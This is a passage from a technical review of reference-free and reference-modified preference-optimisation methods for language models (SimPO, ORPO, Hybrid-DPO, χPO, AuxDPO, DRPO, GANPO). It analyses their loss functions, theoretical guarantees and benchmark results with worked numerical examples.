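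Dropping the reference also saves computation and memory, though less than advocates sometimes suggest. Roitman estimates a saving of 70 to 140 GB of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters, but this assumes that a DPO program would not store the reference's log-probabilities in advance. Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less running time and 10% less memory use than with a standard DPO program.

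### SimPO

The simplest loss without a reference is DPO with every reference margin set to zero. When Liu and colleagues tried this, the model's answers became about twice as long and scored worse than DPO's. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) makes two further changes. It divides each log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer, and it subtracts a constant γ, the target margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

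In their main experiments, Meng and colleagues set β to 2 or 2.5 and γ to between 0.3 and 1.6. With β = 2, γ = 1 and 300 tokens in each answer, the pair with a reference margin of −30 has a gradient weight of 0.77 at a policy margin of −30, 0.74 at −10 and 0.73 at zero. The weight falls to 0.5 only when the chosen answer leads by 0.5 per token, or 150 in total. In DPO, a pair's weight is 0.5 when the policy margin equals the reference margin, so the reference in effect gives each pair its own target, whereas SimPO gives every pair the same one. In both methods, the weight stays positive beyond the target, so the margin can keep growing.

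Dividing by length matters because a longer answer nearly always has a lower total log-probability. If the chosen answer is the longer one, a loss based on totals makes the policy raise the probability of long texts until that answer's total exceeds the shorter one's. Without the division, SimPO's models wrote long, repetitive answers, and the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.82, compared with 0.34 for full SimPO and 0.59 for DPO. DPO does better than SimPO without the division because the reference also gives long answers low probabilities, so subtracting its log-probability removes part of the effect.

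Dividing by length also weakens the argument for dropping the reference. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) repeats the claim that SimPO's reward ranks answers as the policy does when it generates text. This is true of the average log-probability per token, but not of the total for the whole answer. Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9, and the rejected one has 200 tokens with an average of −1.0. SimPO's reward ranks the chosen answer first, but the totals are −270 and −200, so the policy is e^70 times as likely to generate the rejected answer. The average may still be the better guide to quality, but the policy margin is the difference between the totals.

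### Whether dropping the reference explains SimPO's gains

SimPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's in the paper's four main settings. SimPO makes two changes besides dropping the reference, and these could account for the gain. Meng and colleagues ran enough variants on Mistral 7B to check whether they do. The Base model was trained on answers from UltraFeedback, and the Instruct model on answers it had generated.

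| Reference | Divided by length | Target margin | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (DPO) | No | No | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| No | Yes | No | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 15.2% | 23.0% |
| No | No | Yes | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| No (SimPO) | Yes | Yes | 21.5% | 32.1% |

Two pairs of rows differ only in the reference, and it helps in three of the four comparisons they give across the Base and Instruct models. With division by length and no target margin, the reference adds 4.2 points for the Base model and subtracts 9.2 for the Instruct model. With a target margin and no division, it adds 3.3 points for Base and 3.9 for Instruct. For the Base model, dividing DPO's log-ratios by length closes nearly the whole gap to SimPO while keeping the reference.

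The exception is large and hard to explain. The Instruct model wrote both answers in each of its pairs, which should keep most reference margins small, so removing them should have little effect. Each loss also has its own best β and learning rate, so differences in tuning may explain some of these gaps. But the table gives little support to the idea that SimPO performs better because it has no reference.

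### What restrains a SimPO model

SimPO's loss does not use the starting model. Meng and colleagues say the policy stays near that model anyway because the learning rate is small, the preference data is varied, and large models tend to learn new material without forgetting the old. They found a fairly small KL divergence from the starting model, but they measured it on held-out chosen answers, which would not reveal a drift towards answers outside the dataset. They also warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate, although they did not see this happen with proper tuning.

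The released Llama 3 model was retrained with smaller learning rates after users complained that it had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

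Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the chat score by 9 points and lowered the mathematics score by almost 20. So the learning rate does act as a restraint, and it is easy to set too high. Gemma 2 9B, however, scored 87.4% on GSM8K both before training and after SimPO at the highest learning rate.

A frozen reference would probably not have prevented the Llama model's decline. In a separate test on GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt, its score fell from 68.7% to 55.7% with SimPO and to 54.5% with DPO on the same data. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers to SimPO raised the GSM8K score to 64.1%, but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 41.4%.

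### ORPO

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) centres on that supervised loss. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen answers in Anthropic's dialogue data, and found that the rejected answers became more probable too. They concluded that fine-tuning needs a mild penalty on rejected answers, which ORPO adds within a single training stage. ORPO can start from a pretrained model, so there is no fine-tuned copy to serve as a reference.

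Let P(y | x) be the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w\mid x) \;-\; \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{1-P(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answer. The second, weighted by λ, raises the chosen answer's odds relative to the rejected answer's.

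If P is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the second term has a weight of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. With λ = 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, the loss pushes the chosen answer's average log-probability up with a strength of 1.08 and the rejected one's down with a strength of 0.067. Fine-tuning contributes 1 of the 1.08, and that part does not shrink as the odds ratio grows.

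*RainbowPO* (2024) describes the supervised term as ORPO's regulariser. Unlike a reference, this term pulls the policy towards the chosen answers in the dataset, wherever the policy started. It does not always stop their probability from falling. In Hong and colleagues' tests on Mistral, the chosen answers became more probable with λ at 0.1 and 0.5, but at 1.0 both the chosen and the rejected answers became less probable. The model trained with λ = 1.0 also did worse than the one with λ = 0.1 on the extraction, mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, but better on roleplay and the humanities.

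ORPO's results differ widely between research groups. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, Mistral 7B trained with ORPO scored 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2, against 11.0% for the DPO-trained Zephyr, a difference well within the sampling error of about 1 point. Meng and colleagues found that ORPO worked better starting from fine-tuned models than from pretrained ones, but even then it scored below DPO in all four settings. With Llama 3 Instruct, ORPO scored 28.5% and DPO 40.3%, but ORPO kept more of the model's mathematical ability, scoring 64.6% on GSM8K against 49.8% for DPO. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, who used default settings for existing methods, ORPO lowered scores on the instruction-following test IFEval for all three models, in one case from 70.3% to 49.5%.

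### With and without label smoothing

Xu and colleagues also looked at whether a loss without a reference needs some other restraint. Label smoothing trains on each pair as if its label had a small probability ε of being wrong. The margin then stops growing at a finite value, as it does when labellers really disagree. The researchers compared four losses on three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, with five random seeds each. The table gives the average IFEval score across the models.

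| | No smoothing | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| With a reference | 65.9% (DPO) | 64.8% (cDPO) |
| Without a reference | 67.1% (SimPO) | 68.2% (TPO-S) |

Dropping the reference adds 1.2 points on average. The gain is clear on two of the models, at 1.4 and 2.0 points, and almost zero on the third. Smoothing without a reference adds 1.1 points on average, mostly because of a 2.6-point gain on one model. Smoothing DPO, which keeps the reference, lowers the score by 1.0 point on average, with a loss on all three models.

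Xu and colleagues call this an ablation of the reference, but SimPO and TPO-S also divide by length and use a target margin, while DPO and cDPO do neither. In the Mistral Base experiments, dividing by length alone raised DPO's score by 6 points.

Their explanation of why smoothing hurts DPO also conflicts with their own theoretical result that DPO's margin has no limit when the labels agree. They suggest that a frozen reference already limits the margin, so a further limit only removes useful gradient.

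It is also unclear whether TPO-S gains from its finite stopping point. With ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the push reaches zero when the chosen answer leads by about 30 in average log-probability per token. For 300-token answers, that is a total margin of about 9,000, far above the measured margin of 832. If 832 is a total, smoothing had reduced the push by only about a tenth when training ended. The choice of β may matter more. SimPO's usual β is at least 2, and if the baseline used it, the two losses differed at least twentyfold in how quickly a pair's weight falls as its margin grows.

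### Ignoring the reference only where it is negative

Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise aimed at premature satisfaction, where a pair loses weight while the policy still ranks it wrongly. Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, replaces a negative reference margin with zero and leaves the others alone:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \max\{0,\, m_{\mathrm{ref}}\})\big)$$

The method, abbreviated HyPO, is unrelated to the HyPO of Song and colleagues, which adds a KL penalty to DPO. The table shows the gradient weight on two pairs at β = 0.1, early and later in training.

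| Reference margin | Policy margin | DPO | Reference margin set to zero | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | −30 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| −30 | −10 | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.500 | 0.047 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.119 | 0.007 | 0.119 |

On the pair that the reference ranks wrongly, Hybrid-DPO's weight falls to 0.119 only when the policy margin reaches 20.

Yuan and colleagues keep positive reference margins for stability. In a conference summary of the paper, they warn that a model trained without a reference can over-optimise and lose basic language ability. But keeping a positive reference margin makes the push on a pair stronger, as the last two rows show. At any policy margin, Hybrid-DPO's weight is at least as high as that of either alternative on every pair, so a weaker push can't be what keeps its models stable.

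### What the clip does on its own

In the cleanest test, Yuan and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback, once with DPO and once with the clip, keeping the ordinary reference and all other settings the same. They also tried DPO with a supervised loss on the chosen answers, using the best of five strengths for that loss.

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Ranking accuracy |
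|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with supervised loss | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| DPO with the clip | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The judge preferred the clipped model's answers to DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons, more than chance would explain with about 800 prompts. Training took about the same time for both methods.

These runs used β = 0.01, so the clip mattered mainly on pairs with very negative reference margins. It would raise the weight only from 0.45 to 0.52 on the pair that has moved from −30 to −10, but from 0.119 to 0.731 on a pair that has moved from −300 to −100. Even with the clip, the policy ranked almost 40% of held-out pairs wrongly. Liu and colleagues had raised held-out ranking accuracy by more than 20 points by lowering β alone, though with other models and longer training.

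The full recipe, which scored higher than DPO and SimPO in the paper's main comparison, also uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and subtracts a constant of 10 from every margin, much like SimPO's target. Yuan and colleagues removed these two ingredients in turn for two Llama 3 models and averaged the raw and length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2.

| Version | Change from the full recipe |
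|---|---|
| Without the constant | −1.5 points |
| Without the SimPO-trained reference | −4.1 points |
| Clip only | −4.2 points |
| Standard DPO | −8.9 points |

The clip alone therefore accounts for 4.7 of the 8.9 points, about half. Most of the rest comes from the better reference, which requires a complete SimPO run first. The missing test is DPO with the better reference and the constant but without the clip, which would show whether the clip still helps when the reference is good.

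Yuan and colleagues report that Hybrid-DPO had the highest average over six knowledge and reasoning tests in three of four settings. But on GSM8K, a mathematics test, it scored lower than DPO in three of the four settings. With the Llama 3 base model, for example, Hybrid-DPO scored 49.7% and DPO scored 54.7%.

### How many reference margins are negative, and why

The argument for clipping holds only if a better reference is not enough. Yuan and colleagues tested three references, and about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs were still pessimistic under the best one, a SimPO-trained model. The other two, a pretrained Llama 3 8B model and its fine-tuned version, gave even more negative margins.

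That share probably overstates how often the reference misjudges quality, because it was computed from log-probabilities summed over whole answers, while SimPO's objective uses per-token averages. For example, a 300-token chosen answer averaging −0.9 per token beats a 200-token rejected answer averaging −1.0 by SimPO's measure, but the difference between their totals is −70, so the pair counts as pessimistic. This is common in UltraFeedback because its chosen answers tend to be longer than its rejected ones.

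The clip should also favour longer answers, as the version of SimPO that doesn't divide by length did. In DPO, subtracting the reference margin partly corrects for length. Hybrid-DPO removes that correction when the chosen answer is long enough to make the margin negative, but keeps it when the chosen answer is short. The controlled run fits this explanation, since the clip raised the raw win rate by 6.6 points but the length-adjusted win rate by only 4.5.

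### When the reference is right and the label is wrong

Clipping also changes which policy margin minimises the loss when people disagree. If 11.9% of the labels on the pair with a reference margin of −30 favour the other answer, the DPO loss at β = 0.1 is lowest at a policy margin of −10. Hybrid-DPO sets the reference margin to zero for the majority's labels. For the minority's labels the two answers swap roles, so the reference margin is +30 and stays in the loss. The loss is then lowest at a policy margin of about 19. The policy ends up agreeing with the majority, but it no longer maximises the objective from which DPO was derived.

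That may be an improvement if those labels reflect what people want, but the clip does harm if they are mistakes. A negative reference margin can mean that either the reference or the label is wrong, and the loss treats both cases alike. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify the error when the reference correctly disagrees with a wrong label. At a policy margin of −10, the clip would push the policy towards the worse answer about six times as hard as DPO does. Mislabelled pairs are also especially likely to trigger the clip, because swapping the labels on a pair that the reference ranks correctly turns a positive reference margin into a negative one. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how many of UltraFeedback's pessimistic pairs are mislabelled.

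## The view that KL is too weak a restraint

Clipping the reference margin weakens the reference's restraint on the policy for some pairs. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, want to strengthen that restraint everywhere. (They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who counted confident errors.) They keep the frozen reference and argue that KL divergence penalizes the policy too little for making a rare answer common. Their method, χPO, adds a penalty based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence.

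They also disagree with part of the data view. No algorithm can learn from a fixed dataset that an answer missing from it is excellent, but an algorithm can avoid favoring such an answer without evidence. They argue that DPO loses quality because it favors these answers anyway.

### Coverage coefficients

The coverage coefficient of a policy π is the average, over its own answers, of how much more probable it makes them than the reference does:

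$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. The coefficient C is 1 for the reference and 1.64 for a policy that gives A and B 90% and 10% where the reference gives them 50% each. Under the paper's definition, the χ² divergence equals (C − 1)/2, so penalising it amounts to penalising C.

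KL divergence can be small even when the coverage coefficient is very large. Suppose a policy gives 1% of its probability to an answer that the reference produces once in a hundred million samples, and otherwise matches the reference. Its KL divergence is only 0.13, about a third of that in the example with A and B, but its coverage coefficient is about 10,000.

The coefficient matters because it limits how far errors in a learned reward can grow. Let e(y) be the error in the reward of an answer, relative to the reference's other answers, and let ε be its root mean square over answers from the reference. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

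$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}|e(y)| = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,|e(y)|\right] \leq \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\;\varepsilon$$

If ε is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.13 for the policy with a coefficient of 1.64, but it could reach 10 for the one with a coefficient of 10,000.

An algorithm that picks the policy with the highest learned reward may pick one whose reward is badly overestimated. To rule this out, the data must cover every candidate policy, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the largest coefficient among them. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO has this form. For a pessimistic algorithm, which marks down policies that the data cover poorly, the number of comparisons needed to match a given policy π\* grows only with the coefficient of π\*. Since the reference's coefficient is 1, this kind of guarantee also means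 that training will not leave the policy much worse than the reference.

### How far an optimal policy can raise an answer

If all rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can raise an answer's probability by a factor of up to e^(R/β).

χPO penalises the sum of the χ² and KL divergences. With ρ for the optimal policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference's, the optimum satisfies

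$$\rho + \log\rho = \frac{r(x,y) - c(x)}{\beta}$$

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. Both distributions sum to 1, so at least one answer has ρ ≤ 1, and for that answer the left side is at most 1. No other answer has a reward more than R higher, so its left side is at most 1 + R/β, and ρ can't exceed that either. Huang and colleagues state the bound up to a constant factor. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 under KL alone. The limit on lowering an answer's probability is about the same under both penalties.

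The tighter limit also holds back good answers that the reference rarely gives. In the earlier case, the reference gives the better of two answers a probability of only 1%, and that answer has a reward lead of 1. At β = 0.1, the KL optimum raises its probability to 99.6%, while the optimum with the added χ² penalty raises it to 8.7%. With the χ² penalty, reaching 93% requires lowering β to 0.01. The penalty depends only on how rare an answer is, so it applies equally to good and bad answers.

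### The change to the loss

χPO replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with a sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(\rho_w) - \beta\,\phi(\rho_l)\big), \qquad \phi(\rho) = \rho + \log\rho$$

Here ρ_w and ρ_l are the ratios for the chosen and rejected answers under the policy in training. The method also clips the difference inside σ to between −2R and 2R. The logarithm is necessary because a χ² penalty alone can set an answer's probability to exactly zero, which makes it impossible to compute the answer's reward from the policy. The logarithm's weight relative to the χ² term can be any positive number up to 1 without changing the guarantee.

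χPO's effect on a pair depends on whether the chosen answer has become more or less probable than under the reference. The loss pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up with a strength of βw(1 + ρ_w), where w is again the logistic weight. Suppose β = 0.1 for the pair that has moved from a margin of −30 to −10. If the chosen answer gained 5 in log-probability and the rejected one lost 15, the ratio ρ_w is 148 and w(1 + ρ_w) is below 0.00001 even without the clip, compared with a weight of 0.119 for DPO. If instead the chosen answer lost 5 and the rejected one lost 25, both ratios are close to zero and the two methods' weights are nearly equal. So χPO mainly restrains gains above the reference. On a pair the reference ranks wrongly, it can stop raising the chosen answer even earlier than DPO does.

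### The guarantee

The main theorem bounds the shortfall of the trained policy π̂ in average true reward J, compared with any policy π\*. Leaving out constants, it has the form

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}\,\varepsilon \;+\; \beta\, C^{\pi^*} \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

where ε² shrinks in proportion to the number of comparisons, n. The first term is the reward error on π\*'s answers. The second is the cost of caution, which grows with β. The third is the loss from overoptimisation, which grows as β shrinks. With the best β, the whole shortfall is proportional to √(C^π\*/n).

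The χ² penalty keeps the third term small. The reward error on the trained policy's own answers grows at most with the square root of the policy's coefficient C, while the penalty grows with C itself, so beyond some point the penalty on a badly covered policy exceeds anything it can gain from reward errors. Under KL, the penalty on a policy that always gives one rare answer is only β log C, which the √C error bound eventually exceeds.

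### An example with four answers

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four possible answers. The reference policy assigns half its probability to a safe answer worth 0.5. It assigns 1/(2n) to each of two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the rest to a fourth answer worth 0. The learner considers two reward functions, which differ only in which rare answer they rate at 1.

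In about 13% of datasets with n comparisons, neither rare answer appears, so the learner cannot tell from the data which function is right. The table shows the resulting policies for n = 1,000 if the learner then picks the wrong one.

| β | Safe answer, DPO | Overrated answer, DPO | Safe answer, χPO | Overrated answer, χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.006% | 99.99% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.072 | 49% | 51% | 98.9% | 0.4% |
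| 0.145 | 94% | 3% | 87% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.2% | 62% | 0.1% |

With β = 0.03, DPO shifts the policy from the safe answer to one that appeared in no comparison. Every answer in the data becomes less probable than it was under the reference policy. The same displacement occurs in real DPO runs.

A larger β mostly fixes DPO's failure on this prompt. The paper's appendix therefore adds a second prompt, on which the safe answer is better than the others by only a small amount, 0.05 when n = 1,000. Any β large enough to prevent the failure on the first prompt leaves DPO giving the safe answer a probability of at most two thirds on the second, so no single β works for both. DPO still converges in this example, but extremely slowly. Its shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n. Halving a shortfall that shrinks like 1/log n requires squaring the number of comparisons,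 while halving one that shrinks like 1/√n requires four times as many.

Adding a supervised loss on answers from the reference doesn't help, because the two candidate policies score equally well on it. This is a worst-case result, and other researchers found the supervised loss useful in practice. The example also assumes the learner must rate one of the two unseen answers as the best. A learner that could rate both as average would avoid this failure.

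### The summarisation experiment

To test χPO, Huang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
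| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At the usual setting, one epoch with β = 0.05, DPO and χPO tie. χPO is less sensitive to bad settings. At β = 0.005, DPO's win rate collapses, while χPO still wins about half its comparisons. In the two-epoch run, DPO's win rate peaks after about half an epoch and then falls, while χPO's keeps rising before it levels off.

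The comparison does not show that χ² is a better kind of restraint than KL. χPO penalises both divergences, so the same β restrains the policy more than it does in DPO, and the χPO policy did stay closer to the reference in KL. The experiment includes no DPO run with β above 0.05, so it can't show whether DPO would do as well if its policy were kept equally close to the reference.

### Where language models break the theorem's assumptions

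The theorem assumes that the reference wrote both answers in every pair, which is false for UltraFeedback and many other datasets. It also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, exact minimisation of the loss, and a policy class that contains the optimum. Its constants grow exponentially with R. The best β depends on the coverage coefficient of the policy to be matched, which nobody knows in advance. If people's preferences do not come from a single hidden reward, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of that policy. They propose an iterative version of χPO for that case, with a guarantee that needs broader coverage.

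Length is a more serious obstacle, because ratios multiply from token to token. If each token contributes a factor of only 1.05 to the coverage coefficient, a 300-token answer has a coefficient above 2 million. The coefficient is also always at least e^KL. Song and colleagues' better summarisation model, with 1.4 billion parameters, had a KL divergence of 27.1 from its reference, so its coefficient is above 500 billion. No preference dataset is large enough for the theorem to guarantee anything about matching such a policy.

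The limit on ρ is also a difficulty, because it can keep the policy too close to the reference. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, χPO's optimal policy has a KL divergence from the reference of at most log 11, or about 2.4, for a whole answer. Useful policies often seem to need to move further than that. The theory therefore explains why a KL penalty can fail, but it describes policies much closer to the reference than the ones people usually train.

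### When the network cannot represent the optimal policy

χPO's guarantee also assumes away a problem that Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, consider central. DPO's derivation requires a network that can represent the optimal policy. But the implicit rewards that a real network can express form a limited set, and the true reward usually lies outside it.

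In that case DPO picks the closest expressible reward. With unlimited data, the policy that minimises the loss also minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}\big)$$

where n_ij is the number of comparisons between answers i and j, p\*_ij is the true probability that people prefer i to j, and p_ij is the probability that the implicit reward predicts. This is a projection whose result depends on which pairs the dataset happens to compare most often. If the true reward is expressible, the counts don't matter, because one policy makes every term zero.

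Gopalan and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong, using an example with three answers, a, b and c, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each answer has probability 1/3 and the average reward is 1. Making a more likely than c requires raising θ, which makes b, the best answer, less likely.

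Suppose the data contains 50 comparisons of a with c, 5 of a with b, and 5 of b with c. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest at θ = 0.40, where the probabilities are 47% for a, 21% for b and 32% for c, and the average reward falls to 0.90. With equal numbers of each comparison, the minimum is at θ = −0.43, b gets 48%, and the average reward rises to 1.17. Maximising the KL-penalised reward exactly within the same one-parameter family would give an average reward of about 1.42.

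More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the true preference probabilities. Better coverage would not help either, because the reference gives every answer a probability of one third, so no policy has a coverage coefficient above 3. Song and colleagues' guarantee does not apply here because it also requires the true reward to be expressible.

Updating the reference would not help either. If θ = 0.40 became the new reference and training used the same comparisons, the relative margins would start again from zero and the loss would be lowest at θ = 0.80, where the average reward is 0.85. Each further round would repeat the error by adding another 0.40 to θ, so the age of the reference does not matter in this example.

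How much this matters for language models is uncertain. Some misspecification is unavoidable, because a model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. But it also has far more parameters than a preference dataset has pairs, so it can usually fit the labels it sees, as the very large margins measured after long DPO runs suggest. The proofs also use a linear approximation that becomes accurate only when β is large and the policy barely moves, but the most successful β values in chat experiments are often 0.01 or lower.

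### AuxDPO

Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives every answer in the dataset an adjustable offset δ, which training learns along with the policy. For one pair, the first part of the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta \times \text{relative margin} + \delta_w - \delta_l\big)$$

The offsets should absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. Without a constraint, they could fit every label and leave the policy unchanged. A second loss term therefore penalises the squared length of the average of δ(y)∇log π_ref(y | x) over the dataset. When this average is zero, the offsets don't affect which policy maximises the KL-penalised reward, at least in the linear approximation.

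In the example with three answers, the condition requires a and b to have the same offset. If that offset is 1.5, it accounts for most of their lead over c. The policy then only has to account for b's lead over a, and θ moves to −0.5, which gives an average reward of 1.20. This result doesn't depend on how many comparisons of each kind the data contain. The reward is still below the exact optimum of 1.42 because the approximation is poor at β = 1.

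Gopalan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They trained it either on 80% of the questions, with the correct option as the chosen answer, or on UltraFeedback. DPOP is a variant of DPO that penalises any fall in the chosen answer's probability.

| Method | Trained on MMLU-Pro questions | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
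| DPO | 46.6% | 27.1% |
| IPO | 47.2% | 31.7% |
| DPOP | 48.3% | 32.6% |
| AuxDPO | 52.0% | 39.3% |

AuxDPO also ranked more held-out pairs correctly than DPO in all twelve comparisons, which covered three models, two benchmarks and two sources of training data.

The gain after training on UltraFeedback is surprisingly large. Chat preferences are unlikely to teach a model much chemistry or law, so part of the gain may come from answering multiple-choice questions in the right format.

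It is also unclear whether the offsets work for the reason the theory gives. The theory assumes many more possible answers than parameters, so many offsets satisfy the condition. In a real run, the parameters far outnumber the answers in the dataset. Unless the answers' gradients are linearly dependent, only all-zero offsets then satisfy the condition exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The penalty is soft, so training can still use nonzero offsets, but the proof no longer explains what they do.

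### When another model wrote the answers

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025; not the group that derived the margin equations) study a different kind of misspecification in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. They call a reference misspecified when it differs from the policy that generated the dataset's answers, however recent the reference is.

Their method, DRPO, estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to those in the data. It starts with a preference model's prediction, then adds a correction based on that model's errors on the labelled pairs. It weights each error by the policy's probability for the answer divided by the reference's. If the preference model is right, its errors average to zero whatever the weights. If the reference is right, the weights are correct and the correction removes the preference model's bias. The estimate is therefore "doubly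 robust", meaning only one of the two has to be right.

The bound on DRPO's shortfall contains the product of the reference's error and the reward model's error. If these are 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.02, while the corresponding terms in the bounds for DPO and PPO are 0.2 and 0.1. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that DPO does worse whenever another model wrote the answers. Liu and colleagues sometimes improved DPO by using borrowed references.

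Xu and colleagues confirmed the property in a test on film reviews. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference with a model that had not been fine-tuned, or both, and the estimate was far off only when both were wrong. For summarising Reddit posts, they used a reference fine-tuned on a filtered part of the data. GPT-4o preferred DRPO's summaries to IPO's in 98.5% of comparisons and to ORPO's in 57.5%. The results give mixed support to the idea that a wrong reference hurts other methods that use one. DRPO's narrow lead over ORPO, which has no reference, fits that idea, but DRPO also won 90% of comparisons with CPO, which has no reference either. On dialogue, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model did about as well as DPO.

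DRPO keeps the KL penalty, and its theorem requires the data to cover every candidate policy, a strong condition that χPO avoids. Its weights are also unreliable for long answers because small differences between models compound. If two models consistently differ by 0.01 in log-probability per token, their probabilities for a 300-token answer differ by a factor of 20. The implementation clips the weights, which limits this effect but makes the correction inexact.

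*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mainly treats the opposite case, in which the reference is known and the preference model is wrong. Its method samples extra answers from the reference and labels them with a second, more flexible preference model, which makes the estimated reward less variable. Double robustness is only a by-product of this method, and the results provide little evidence about what happens when the reference is bad.

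### Distance between internal representations

KL and χ² both compare the probabilities that two models assign to text. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, consider this a crude measure of how similarly the models behave. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share almost no tokens but mean nearly the same thing, while "Hi there" and "Hit there" differ by only one letter but have different meanings.

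Their method, GANPO, adds a penalty on the difference between the policy's internal vectors and those of the frozen reference. Nobody can write down the probability distribution of such vectors, so a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell which model produced them, while the policy learns to make its vectors harder to distinguish from the reference's. GANPO uses one discriminator for chosen answers and another for rejected ones, and works with either DPO or SimPO as the main loss.

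| Model | DPO | DPO with GANPO | SimPO | SimPO with GANPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.8% | 29.7% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32.3% | 33.9% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

These length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Each gain alone could be noise, though all four are in the same direction. The benefit was clearer when Jiang and colleagues made Gemma's sampling more random by raising the temperature from 0 to 1. DPO's accuracy on IFEval fell by nearly 20%, and GANPO's fell less.

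GANPO's gains may not come from keeping the policy close to the reference. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a fixed penalty on squared distance, Gemma scored 27.0%, slightly below plain DPO. GANPO also compares the policy and the reference on answers in the dataset, so it does not directly restrain the policy on other answers. Jiang and colleagues warn that the policy can inherit the reference's flaws, because GANPO pulls it towards the reference's representations.

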